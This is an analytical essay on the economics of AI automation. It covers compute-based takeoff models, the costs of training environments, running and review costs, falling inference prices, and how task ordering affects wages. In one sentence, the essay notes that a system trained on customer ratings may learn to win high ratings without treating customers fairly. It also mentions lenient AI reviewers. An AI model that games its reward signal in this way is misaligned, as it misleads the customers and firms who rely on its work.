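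Davidson measures training in *effective compute*, the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms let developers get the same result with half the computing, effective compute has doubled. His best guess was that training a system for all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one for the first fifth of them. If effective compute in the largest training run grew about threefold a year, this increase would take eight years. His more detailed simulation of the economy, which included AI speeding up AI research, shortened this to five years. Allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs gave a median of about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years.

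The factor of 10,000 is very uncertain. Davidson considered anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. The reasons on each side resemble those in the dispute about shared and uneven abilities. In a post about a draft of the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he points out that human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, which could do few human tasks. Making an AI model three times larger takes about ten times as much training compute, so the gap might be small. But this argument treats intelligence as a single scale. AI may find some tasks far easier than people do and others far harder, so it could become able to do the first fifth of tasks long before the rest.

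The post also lists features that should make a task easier for AI to learn: plenty of examples exist, the task resembles what the model did in training (such as predicting text), feedback comes quickly, checking an answer is easier than producing one, and mistakes do little harm. By these criteria, an AI system should learn to extract the date of loss from a claim form long before it learns to negotiate a settlement over several months.

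Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the whole economy, turns the link between training and tasks into a formula. Tasks lie on a line from easy to hard. Up to a certain level of effective compute C₀, AI can do only a starting share f₀ of them. At a higher level T, it can do them all. In between, the share is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

where C is the effective compute of the largest training run. Using Davidson's numbers for illustration, let f₀ be 20% and T be 10,000 times C₀. Every tenfold increase in C then adds 20 percentage points, so the share goes from 20% to 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The steps are equal by assumption. If most tasks needed nearly the same abilities, as in the case for a sudden jump, the curve would be almost flat and then very steep.

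GATE also includes a partial substitute for training. A developer can let a system work longer on each task, for example by producing many candidate answers and selecting the best. According to estimates that Epoch AI cites, one to two orders of magnitude more compute at the time of use can replace about one order of magnitude of training. If a task needs training compute Cⱼ and the largest run so far has used only C, the running cost is

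r = r_min × (Cⱼ/C)^m

where r_min is the running cost with enough training and m is between 1 and 2. Suppose an unusual claim would cost 50 cents to assess with a sufficiently trained system, but needs ten times more training than any system has had. With m = 2 it costs 100 times as much, or $50. A handler who does it for $30 is cheaper, so the insurer should wait for a better-trained system even though the present one could do the job.

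Whether the developer should build that better-trained system also depends on a break-even point. If the extra training costs $1 billion and lets the insurer replace the $30 handler with a 50-cent system, it saves $29.50 on each such claim and pays for itself after about 34 million claims or similar tasks. A general system can reach that number more easily because its uses can come from many industries. The known techniques for substituting for training, even combined, rarely make up for more than a few orders of magnitude of it, and closing a larger gap requires more training.

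Epoch AI warns that GATE's numbers are not Epoch AI's forecasts and are much less reliable than the general patterns the model shows. The formula for the share of tasks is a convenient assumption that is not based on measurements of real tasks. Neither GATE nor Davidson's model includes data or training environments as a separate input, and this limitation matters more for the six-step argument. In both models, once the training run is large enough, the next task needs no extra work from the developer. Both therefore assume premise 2 and provide no evidence for it.

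Newer evidence about the size of the shared cost comes from Anthropic. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps) to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure covers all stages of training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, but a reply to that post adds that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the models below that level included some that advanced the frontier, and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*).

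GATE's figures for the H100, an AI chip that costs about $30,000, imply that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 3,300 chips running at full speed for a year. Buying those chips would cost about $100 million, or one cent per use if the model is used ten billion times. This is a rough estimate that leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, and real training runs are less efficient. Still, the cost of training compute is probably not what keeps rare tasks from being worth automating with the frontier models that Kaplan describes.

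The disclosure is consistent with Davidson's model and GATE, since both count better algorithms as more effective compute. But it means physical compute alone is a poor guide to how many tasks a model can do. Even effective compute may be too simple a measure. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses algorithms that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. If an improvement adds 10% at one scale and 300% at another, no single number describes its effect.

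### What developers choose to train

Kaplan's article distinguishes between two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text, which improves it at almost everything, including tasks its developers never thought about. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers teach it to do things like write code and solve science problems, and someone has to decide what it should practise.

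To train a model on insurance claims in this way, a developer builds a *training environment*. It consists of a copy of the software claims handlers use, filled with made-up or anonymised claims, and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores each decision. The model attempts the claims many thousands of times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. Experienced handlers may have to write the cases, supply correct answers and explain what makes a decision wrong. The developer pays for all this once and can sell the trained model to every insurer.

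The set-up cost for one insurer's task then has two parts. If the developer spends E on the environment and expert data, N is the number of uses across all customers, and I is what this insurer spends on fitting the system to its own files and rules over its own n uses, the rule becomes

E/N + I/n + r < w

A high E is no obstacle for burst pipes, because N is enormous, but it matters for tasks that are rare everywhere. Developers therefore have reason to start with work that is frequent and well paid, and with work that is cheap to grade, because cheap grading lowers E.

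The researcher Daniel Paleka argued in 2025 that developers have a further reason to favour automating AI research, which is that it speeds up all their later work. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, he divides the history of AI into three phases. At first, researchers trained a separate system for each task. From 2019 to 2023, they trained models on broad data from the internet, and the models improved at all kinds of tasks. Since then, developers have again been selecting what to teach, using carefully chosen data and training environments. Paleka thinks that every serious developer wants to automate AI research above all, and that until this is done, other tasks matter mainly for raising money.

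He predicts that AI research will be automated fairly steadily, because developers are always working on it and pick up any easy gain at once. A teacher or a novelist would notice less change at first, then faster change once developers turn to the rest of the economy. Before then, he expects a year or two in which public models do much worse at other work than they could with a little effort from developers.

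Under the break-even rule, the second phase might be abrupt. Building environments and graders is largely programming and research, so systems that can do AI research could probably do much of it, and E would fall for thousands of tasks at about the same time. But Paleka may overstate how long developers will neglect other work. They need revenue, and the tests OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in 2026 already included computer-aided design, data science and reading sheet music. His explanation fits the early lead of coding agents, but that lead has other possible causes, such as the large amount of code on the internet and the ease of testing whether a program runs.

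The cost of adding a task depends largely on how far skills carry over to tasks the model wasn't trained on. Suppose a training environment costs $1 million. If it improves only the task it represents, the model must do that task about 105,000 times to recover the cost, as in the first example. If it also makes the model good enough at 99 related tasks, each task's share of the cost is $10,000, which takes about 1,050 uses to recover. If skills carried over perfectly, the next task would need no new environment, and the only remaining cost would be the customer's $500 of instruction.

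Paleka expects some carry-over between tasks as reinforcement learning grows, but less than in the years of broad training, because he thinks the missing abilities are more specialised and less related to one another. The uneven improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra fit his view, but they could also arise because some tests leave more room for improvement than others. A better experiment would be to train a model in environments for some occupations and measure its gains in occupations it had never practised. Premise 2 would have strong support if the gains were nearly as large in the unpractised occupations. If they were close to zero there, Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that each small task needs its own training would apply to much of the economy.

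Carry-over between tasks matters less where training is cheap. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that a task is exposed to automation if its results can be reduced to a metric, however much education the task takes, because the metric gives training a target. Older theories of automation instead distinguished routine from non-routine work, and would have considered radiologists and lawyers safe.

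The amount of measurable work can grow. For example, AI systems can turn recorded phone calls into data on what agents said and how customers responded. Experts also make their own work measurable when they turn what they know into training data. They have good reason to do this even though the data helps to replace them, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse." A senior claims handler might earn more in a month writing test cases than in a month handling claims. Refusing would do little to protect the handler's job if any of a thousand others would accept.

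This paper is theoretical, and its argument depends heavily on what counts as "measurable". Almost any task has some metric, but the metric may be poor or slow. It is fairly easy to score whether an insurer paid a claim correctly by checking against past decisions. Whether the customer felt fairly treated may only become clear a year later, when they decide whether to renew, and the price of the policy affects that decision too. A developer can train on customers' ratings straight after the call, but the system may learn to get high ratings without treating customers fairly. So E is low for the first kind of task and high or unknown for the second. General intelligence helps with the second kind only if the system can work out what a good result is without anyone scoring it.

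### Why narrow systems may still be cheaper

Some people expect narrow systems to stay cheaper than general ones. They argue that a firm can automate three tasks by training three small systems independently, while one system that does all three equally well is harder to build and needs more compute. A general system also has abilities that an insurer would never use, and these add to the chip time needed to read each claim. For work that does require general intelligence, hiring a person may be cheaper.

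The rule can test this. Suppose a narrow system costs $1 million to set up and $0.05 to run. A general system costs $500 to set up and $0.50 to run, and a person charges $10. The cost per use is then:

| Number of uses | Person | General system | Narrow system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10.00 | $25.50 | $50,000.05 |
| 1,000 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $1,000.05 |
| 100,000 | $10.00 | $0.51 | $10.05 |
| 10,000,000 | $10.00 | $0.50 | $0.15 |

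The person is cheapest up to 52 uses, the general system from there to about 2.2 million, and the narrow system beyond that. With these numbers, the doubters are right about the most frequent tasks, such as sorting mail or checking card payments for fraud. But step 5 is only the claim that any cognitive task becomes cheap to automate, and a narrow system that does the task for 15 cents supports that claim just as well as a general one.

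A general system can also make a narrow one cheaper to set up, by writing its software and producing its training examples. If this cut the narrow system's set-up cost to $50,000, the narrow system would be cheaper overall after about 110,000 uses. A firm might use the general system for a new task at first, then switch to a narrow one when the volume is high enough.

A stronger version of the objection is that if narrow systems take all the frequent tasks, a general system has to earn back its development cost from the rare ones. If it costs $10 billion to develop and saves $9.50 on each use, it needs a little over a billion uses. Somebody who does ten tasks a day for 250 days does 2,500 a year, so this is a year's work for about 420,000 people. The United States alone has several times that many people in office jobs, and a good part of what they do is probably too varied for narrow systems.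 The $10 billion would therefore be a reasonable investment if the system really could be adapted to each of those tasks for $500 and then run for 50 cents a use.

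## What it costs to run and check the system

Premise 4 compares r, the cost of running the system on a task, with w, the cost of having a person do the same task. In the burst-pipe example, r was 50 cents and w was $30, which seems to support the premise. But each automated claim cost $8.50, including $4 for a handler to check the decision, and cheaper computing doesn't reduce that $4.

### A rule that includes checking

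Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, put both costs into one rule, as part of a model of how AI affects employment. They take a task that occupies a person for one hour, so w is both the hourly wage and the human cost of the task. An AI system needs k units of compute to produce an acceptable result, including any failed attempts. Each unit costs p, and γ measures how efficiently the system uses it. A person then spends a fraction h of an hour reviewing and correcting the result. The firm gives the task to AI if

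(p × k)/γ + h × w ≤ w

The two terms on the left are the running cost r and the review cost v from the earlier formula. Set-up cost is missing because Esposito and Zhang assume the firm has already connected the system to its files. They also assume the person and the system deliver work of the same quality.

Solving for k gives a cutoff:

k* = γ × (1 − h) × w / p

The firm automates every task that needs at most k* units of compute. Suppose the wage is $60 an hour, review takes 15 minutes (so h is 0.25), efficiency is 1 and a unit of compute costs $2. The cutoff k* is then 0.75 × 60 / 2 = 22.5 units. If the price of compute falls to 20 cents, the cutoff rises to 225 units. With AI, a task that needs 100 units costs $215 at the old price and $35 at the new one.

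The gains look different for a task that was already worth automating, such as one that needs 10 units:

| Price per unit | Cutoff (units) | Running cost | Review cost | Total, against $60 for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 22.5 | $20.00 | $15.00 | $35.00 |
| $0.20 | 225 | $2.00 | $15.00 | $17.00 |
| $0.02 | 2,250 | $0.20 | $15.00 | $15.20 |
| Free | No limit | $0.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |

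The first tenfold fall in the price of compute saves $18 per task, the second saves $1.80, and all further falls combined save at most 20 cents. Even free compute saves only three quarters of the human cost, because a person still spends 15 minutes checking each result. If a person must still spend a fraction h of the original time on each task, automation can make the task cheaper by a factor of at most 1/h. When checking takes as long as doing the work, h is 1 and the firm saves nothing, even if compute is free.

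Review has less effect on which tasks a firm automates, unless it takes up most of the time. Cutting h from 0.25 to 0.05 raises the cutoff only from 22.5 units to 28.5, whereas cutting h from 0.9 to 0.25 raises it from 3 units to 22.5.

A lot therefore depends on h, which Esposito and Zhang don't estimate. They assume it is 0.20 for every task in every scenario, which would limit the gain from automation to a factor of five. In practice h must differ greatly between, say, a legal opinion and a program that comes with automatic tests.

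Their rule also uses the same wage for the reviewer and the worker. In *Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026), a firm that uses agents describes scrapping several $60,000 marketing jobs and hiring one person at a far higher salary. If a reviewer earns $120 an hour and the worker earned $60, 15 minutes of review costs half as much as an hour of the original work, rather than a quarter.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

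The running cost of any particular task is falling very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured this for Epoch AI using five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They worked out the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates over three years. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly thirteenfold a year.

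One of their examples is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

If the running cost fell thirteenfold a year, the $20 in the table would drop to about $1.50 in twelve months. Better chips account for only a small part of this. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. If chips had kept improving at that rate, other factors would have to cut the cost nearly ninefold each year. The main one is probably that newer models need less computing to reach the same answer.

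Prices fall fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that prices dropped by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. In the earlier example, a 66% drop would cut the cost of assessing the unusual claim from $50 to $17 in three months, below the handler's $30.

The thirteenfold figure is rough. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall five to ten times a year, and the earlier estimates it cites range from about 3 to 1,000 times, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Benchmark questions also have known answers, and developers may tune their models to those questions, so the price of messier work could be falling more slowly. But even at fivefold a year, a running cost of $20 would fall to 16 cents after three years.

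Another objection, which Nils Lehr raised in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, is that AI companies have been losing money, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in price. This could matter for an employer who plans to depend on today's prices, but it can't explain much of the trend. A company that starts selling at half its costs halves its price once, whereas the measured price has fallen by much more than half every year.

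### Why the bills are rising

Many companies' AI bills have nevertheless risen. AI developers usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text averaging slightly less than a word. In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, told Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, relays his remark and reports that Uber's engineers had already used up the company's AI budget for the year and that some heavy users elsewhere had monthly token bills above $150,000. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'You just hired a million bad employees'*, cites an executive's estimate that token spending rose from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July. Hale (2026), in *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'*, reports a forecast that AI coding will cost more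 than developers' salaries by 2028.

These figures are weaker evidence against premise 4 than they seem. Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, so its compute may include training experiments that no employee could do by hand. More importantly, a comparison with salaries leaves out what the money bought. Spending $15,000 a month on tokens is cheap if it lets an engineer do the work of four people, but wasteful if the agents produce code that nobody needs. Some of the spending was clearly wasted, since Landymore describes engineers competing to use the most tokens.

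The running cost of one task is

r = price per token × tokens per task

and the two factors have moved very differently. According to Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, companies now ask models to do far more reasoning and far more work, especially through agents that inspect and rewrite whole codebases. Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*, reports his explanation, which also includes higher profit margins for AI vendors.

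The price of a token from a leading model has not fallen much. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens in 2023, and Claude Fable 5.2 cost $40 when Anthropic released it in November 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). An employer gets the thirteenfold fall in price only by keeping the level of ability fixed and switching to whichever model now provides it most cheaply. An employer who always buys the best model gets more ability instead of a lower price.

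The best model may also use many tokens. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Artificial Analysis found Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model. If a burst-pipe claim cost that much to run, $4 of checking would bring the total to $30.54, slightly more than the handler costs. An insurer has no reason to pay this, because burst-pipe claims are much easier than the benchmark tasks and a cheaper model would do. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, similarly say that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2.

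A firm's bill per assignment can rise even as the price of a given task falls. In an invented example, a firm first uses an agent for tasks that take a person 15 minutes. At $60 an hour, the person costs $15 per task and the agent costs $1.30. A year later, the agent can do the same tasks for 10 cents each, but the firm now uses it for assignments that take a person eight hours. For each of these, the agent costs $20 and the person would cost $480. The bill per assignment has risen about fifteenfold, while the agent's cost has fallen from about 9% of the person's to about 4%.

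The average cost can hide a lot of variation. Hämäläinen says the same task can cost up to 30 times more in one run than in another, because agents take different routes to the same result. If nine runs in ten cost $1 and the tenth costs $30, the average is $3.90, but a firm that tried the agent only a few times could easily expect to pay $1 per run.

### What agents cost per hour of human work

The best test of premise 4 would compare the cost of running an agent on a task with a person's pay for the same task. METR, which tests AI systems, has data on this for software tasks. It estimates each system's *time horizon*, the length of task the system succeeds at half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

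In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart of how this horizon grows with spending per task. He divided the spending by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. The human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour. At the spending level where its hourly cost was lowest, each AI system cost much less, from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3.

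Systems cost far more to run near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of 45 minutes but $120 an hour on tasks of two hours. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and would still fail half the time. Ord saw this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising along with ability. If so, forecasts based on time horizons would predict practical use too early, because systems would be too expensive when they first managed the longer tasks. He warned that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates, and that the real prices might be several times lower.

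METR's records of individual runs show a much lower cost. When a model completed a task close to its time horizon, the median run cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, and this share did not rise from one model to the next. The horizon still doubled about every three months when successes counted only if they cost less than 1/32 of the human price.

The two results differ mainly in what they count as the cost. Ord used the budget a system needs to reach its horizon, and that budget has to cover some tasks much longer than the horizon. For GPT-5 that budget was more than $10 a task, whereas the median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29. An employer pays for what the runs use, not for the whole budget, so $1.29 is closer to a real bill. It is probably somewhat too low, because it omits failed runs and models tend to succeed at the tasks that happen to be cheap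 for them.

So premise 4 seems to hold by a wide margin for software work that a system can already do, with exceptions among the newest and most demanding uses. But checking the work can cost more than running the system. At 3% of $120, an hour's work costs $3.60 in compute, while two minutes of an engineer's time to check it costs $4. METR can score most of its tasks automatically, but an employer who gets the same results has to find out which half are right.

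### What would make checking cheaper

Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article distinguishes the price of thought from "the price of trust", which includes retries and paying someone to sign off the work. The commenter predicts that the price of trust will fall much more slowly, which is plausible because most of it pays for people's time.

Tests at Epoch AI suggest that AI systems' professional work still needs a good deal of checking. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to staff. The best systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two models and four others fell short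 of the standard for an employee. A result that meets two thirds of the requirements probably saves less than two thirds of the work, since somebody has to read all of it to find what is missing.

A system can make many mistakes and still be useful if they are easy to spot. Hämäläinen's rule of thumb is that if a task takes a person an hour and checking takes six minutes, an agent can start to save time once it succeeds in more than 10% of attempts. At exactly 10%, the firm checks an average of ten attempts for each good one, which takes an hour and so saves no time. At 50%, it checks an average of two, which takes 12 minutes, so h is 0.2, the value that Esposito and Zhang assume.

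This rule of thumb leaves out the cost of compute. If each attempt cost $26.54, as in the Fable 5.2 measurements, and the person earned $60 an hour, the agent would have to succeed more than 54% of the time to save money. The rule also holds only if six minutes is enough to catch every bad result.

Greater reliability lowers h by reducing the number of attempts and corrections. Making each result quicker to inspect also lowers it. A claims system could quote the clause it relied on and mark the relevant part of the photograph, so that the handler can confirm the decision in one minute instead of six. For some work, a machine can do most of the checking. Software can run a set of tests on a program or verify every step of a mathematical proof, but a person still has to make sure that the test or the theorem is the right one.

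Having a second AI system review the first one's work would reduce the cost of checking the most. It would replace part of h × w, which rises with wages, with a running cost that falls several-fold a year. This works only if the reviewer notices what the first system missed, and the shared failures and the lenient AI judge described earlier are reasons to doubt that it would. A reviewer with different training or better tools might do better.

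### Errors that are rare but expensive

An employer can also check fewer results. If a check costs C, catches a fraction d of the errors, and an error happens with probability e and costs L, then checking pays only if

e × d × L > C

In the insurance office, a check costs $4. Suppose handlers catch 90% of the system's errors and a typical error costs the insurer $200. Checking is worthwhile if the system gets more than about 2.2% of claims wrong. At an error rate of 1%, each check prevents an average loss of only $1.80, so the insurer should stop checking, or check only a few claims to make sure the rate hasn't changed.

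Now suppose that one decision in 10,000 is a different kind of mistake, such as a wrongful refusal that leads to a lawsuit and costs $500,000. A check that catches 90% of these mistakes saves an average of $45 per claim, so the insurer should keep paying $4 for it even though the system avoids this mistake 99.99% of the time. Checking would become unprofitable only if the rate of these mistakes fell below one in 112,500.

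The insurer would also need evidence that the error rate was that low. To be 95% confident that errors happen less often than once in 112,500 cases, a tester needs about 337,000 cases in a row without one, nearly seven times the 50,000 claims in the original example. A supplier could pool results from many insurers, but would have to restart the count for each new version of the model, because it might make different mistakes. Human checking may also get worse as the system improves, because someone who has approved thousands of correct decisions is likely to read the next one less carefully.

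But handlers also make expensive mistakes. If handlers working alone wrongly refuse one claim in 5,000, with the same consequences, the unchecked system is twice as safe. The insurer might still want to check the system's decisions, but it would be paying for better quality than it had before, and it could consider checking the handlers' decisions too. The comparison is less favourable to the system if its errors are connected, because a system that misreads a clause may get every claim involving that clause wrong until somebody notices, whereas a handler who misreads it gets only some of them wrong.

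The total cost depends on whether the insurer can tell in advance which claims are risky. If almost all the expensive errors occur in the 5% of claims with the largest sums at stake, checking only those costs an average of 20 cents per claim, and the insurer keeps most of the savings from automation. If any claim can lead to a lawsuit, the insurer has to keep checking them all, and cheaper compute can save it at most another 50 cents per claim.

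## Which tasks are automated first when compute is scarce

So far we have assumed that the insurer can buy as much compute as it wants at a fixed price. This is reasonable for one firm but not for a whole economy, because the number of chips at any time is limited. A chip being used to read insurance claims can't also be used to check a bridge design. Even if machines could do every task, they couldn't do all of them at once, and people would go on doing the rest.

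### Pay per unit of compute

Suppose people who do task A earn $50 an hour, and a machine needs one unit of compute to do an hour's worth of it. People who do task B earn $200 an hour, but a machine needs ten units to do an hour's worth of it. A unit of compute therefore replaces $50 worth of work in A but only $20 worth in B, which makes A the better target even though B's workers cost more. If compute costs $30 a unit, automating an hour of A saves $20, while automating an hour of B costs $300, which is $100 more than paying a person. People keep doing B until the price of compute falls below $20 a unit.

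The $30 price depends on what else firms could do with the compute. Say the economy needs 1,000 hours of A a day and has 1,500 units of compute. Firms use 1,000 units on A and the other 500 on the next most valuable task, C, where each unit replaces $30 worth of work. If 500 units can't handle all of C, firms competing to automate it bid the price up to $30, and anyone who wants to automate B has to outbid them. Once there is enough compute for all of C, the price falls towards $20 and firms start to automate B.

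The order can change without any new chips. If a better algorithm cuts the compute for an hour of B from ten units to three, each unit replaces $67 worth of work and B overtakes A. Checking matters too. In the notation of Esposito and Zhang's rule, with efficiency set to 1, the wages that a unit of compute saves are

(1 − h) × w / k

where h is the share of the original time that a person spends on review, w the hourly wage and k the compute the task needs. If an hour of A takes 40 minutes to check, a unit of compute spent on it saves only about $17. If an hour of B takes three minutes to check, a unit spent on it saves $19, so B goes first even with the original algorithm.

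### Restrepo's model of a whole economy

These examples treat wages as fixed, but wages change when machines take over a large part of the work. Restrepo lets wages and the price of compute adjust together. The amount of each kind of work ω that the economy gets done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

where L(ω) is the number of hours people spend on it, Q(ω) the compute that machines use on it, and α(ω) the compute needed to match one hour of a person's work. Total output depends on the amounts of all the different kinds of work. People have limited hours and can only do work that suits their skills, and the compute used on all tasks can't exceed the total supply. AGI makes every α finite, but whether machines should do a particular task depends on what else the compute could produce.

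In Restrepo's account, the order in which tasks are automated depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. If compute is the limiting factor, machines take over the tasks within each skill in order of α, the compute needed to replace a unit of human work, starting with the lowest. People with the same skill earn the same wage whichever of these tasks they do, so automating the task with the lowest α saves the most in wages per unit of compute. Wages for each skill fall gradually while machines take over its tasks, but total wages across the economy keep rising. If algorithms are the limiting factor, there is compute to spare, so firms automate each task as soon as somebody finds out how, and wages can rise or fall suddenly.

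In the long run, whether a kind of work is automated depends on whether the economy can grow without more of it. *Bottleneck work* has to expand along with the economy, or its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. *Supplementary work* can stay at its present level without limiting growth. Restrepo suggests that this may be true of crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging and academic economics. In the model, machines eventually do all bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, but may never take over some supplementary work.

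This result seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, which Simon expected to keep people employed at whatever machines were relatively worst at. A small invented economy shows why it doesn't. Suppose each unit of output takes one hour of A and one hour of B, with the same compute requirements as before (one unit and ten). People have 100 hours in total. Their comparative advantage is in B, so let them do all of it and leave A to machines. With 100 units of compute, the economy produces 100 units of output. With 1,000 units of compute it still produces only 100, because there is nobody to do more of B, and 900 units of compute are idle. It does better if machines help with B:

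| Units of compute | Output if only people do B | Output if machines also do B | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 182 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 9,182 | 1% |

People still spend all their time on B, so comparative advantage determines what they do, but it doesn't stop machines from doing B too. As Restrepo points out, Ricardo's original argument about trade implies only that at least one of two countries specialises. A large enough country makes both goods, and the machines in this model are like a very large country.

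Once machines also do B, an hour of a person's work on it is worth exactly the ten units of compute it saves. In the table, a unit of compute adds 1/11 of a unit of output, so people earn 10/11 of a unit per hour, or about 0.91, however much compute there is. Without machines, they would earn only half a unit per hour, because they would have to split their 100 hours between A and B and would produce 50 units. But even with the higher wage, their share of income falls to almost nothing, because all further growth goes to the owners of compute.

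The wage can also fall when machines first become able to do B. With 1,000 units of compute and no algorithm for B, only people's hours limit output, so each hour is worth one unit of output. An algorithm for B raises output from 100 to 182 but lowers the wage from 1 to 0.91. If later improvements cut the compute for an hour of B from ten units to one, the wage falls to 0.5, the same as with no machines.

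Restrepo proves that total wages in this model can't fall below their level before AGI, because people could always leave and produce things among themselves as they did before. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. It fails if people also need land or energy and have to compete with machine owners for them. This is a serious limitation, since data centres need a lot of energy and almost all work takes some.

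For supplementary work that machines never take over, wages are lower than the cost of the compute needed to replace the workers. If wages were higher, somebody would automate the work. A hotel receptionist may keep the job because it pays too little to justify using compute on it. In the earlier example, automating a task that pays $20 an hour and needs two units of compute would save $10 in wages per unit, so people keep doing it even after machines have taken over B.

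The distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work is more useful for predicting where compute ends up than which tasks will be automated next year. But in Restrepo's model, it is best to give research a larger share of compute early on than in the long run, because new knowledge makes all later work more productive. Paleka's prediction that developers will automate AI research before other work has a similar logic. Ranking tasks by pay per unit of compute would undervalue research, since a researcher's wage doesn't include most of the value of a discovery to everyone else.

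### Why wages might fall before the last task

The idea that machines take over more jobs as they get cheaper predates current AI. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, written no earlier than 1998, arranges all jobs in a line, starting with those at which people have the smallest advantage over computers. Computers do every job up to a certain point in the line, and people do the rest. For the job at that point, a worker's wage equals the cost of the computer labour that would replace them. As computers get cheaper, they take over the next jobs in the line.

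In Hanson's model, each job makes the others more valuable, so while computers do only a few jobs, cheaper computers raise the wages of people doing the rest. Once computers do most jobs, further progress can make wages fall about as fast as computer prices. Hanson says wages can keep rising even then if people's advantage in the remaining jobs is unlimited, or if the owners of capital strongly want services that only humans can provide.

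Computers could take over many jobs quickly. Hanson's example ranks jobs by people's advantage over computers, and assumes that this advantage is three times as large at the job three quarters of the way up the ranking as at the job one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing 25% of jobs to doing 75% in four years. Wages in the model are proportional to output per person times the share of jobs that people still do. Over those four years, output per person rises about 2.2-fold but people's share of jobs falls from 75% to 25%, so wages drop by about a quarter.

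The result depends heavily on the factor of three. If the advantage were a thousand times as large at the later job, the same trends would take about 15 years to move the border that far. Growth of 22% a year is also far outside historical experience, though Hanson would expect similar growth once machines do much of the work.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also order tasks, but by the amount of compute a machine needs to do them. They divide work into much smaller tasks than job descriptions do. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, making slides and noticing from students' faces that they are lost. Machines can do every task below a compute threshold, which rises exponentially. Unlike in Restrepo's model, a task's complexity affects only when machines can do it. Once they can, a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour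 in any task. Whether machines do all the tasks below the threshold therefore depends on whether there is enough capital.

In this model, wages can collapse while many tasks still need people, because workers crowd into the tasks that are left. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital, one unit of labour and tasks that are poor substitutes for each other. When machines can do 80% of tasks, each of those tasks gets 12.5 units of capital and each of the others gets 5 units of labour. Labour is much scarcer, so the wage is 98 times the return on a unit of capital. At 90%, each automated task gets 11.1 units of capital, each of the others gets 10 units of labour, and the wage is only 1.7 times the return on capital. At 91%, the wage equals the return on capital, although 9% of tasks still need a person.

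In a simulation in which full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse there too, but begin to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up and labour is scarce again. The collapse therefore happens when automation outpaces investment, and doesn't depend only on how many tasks machines can do.

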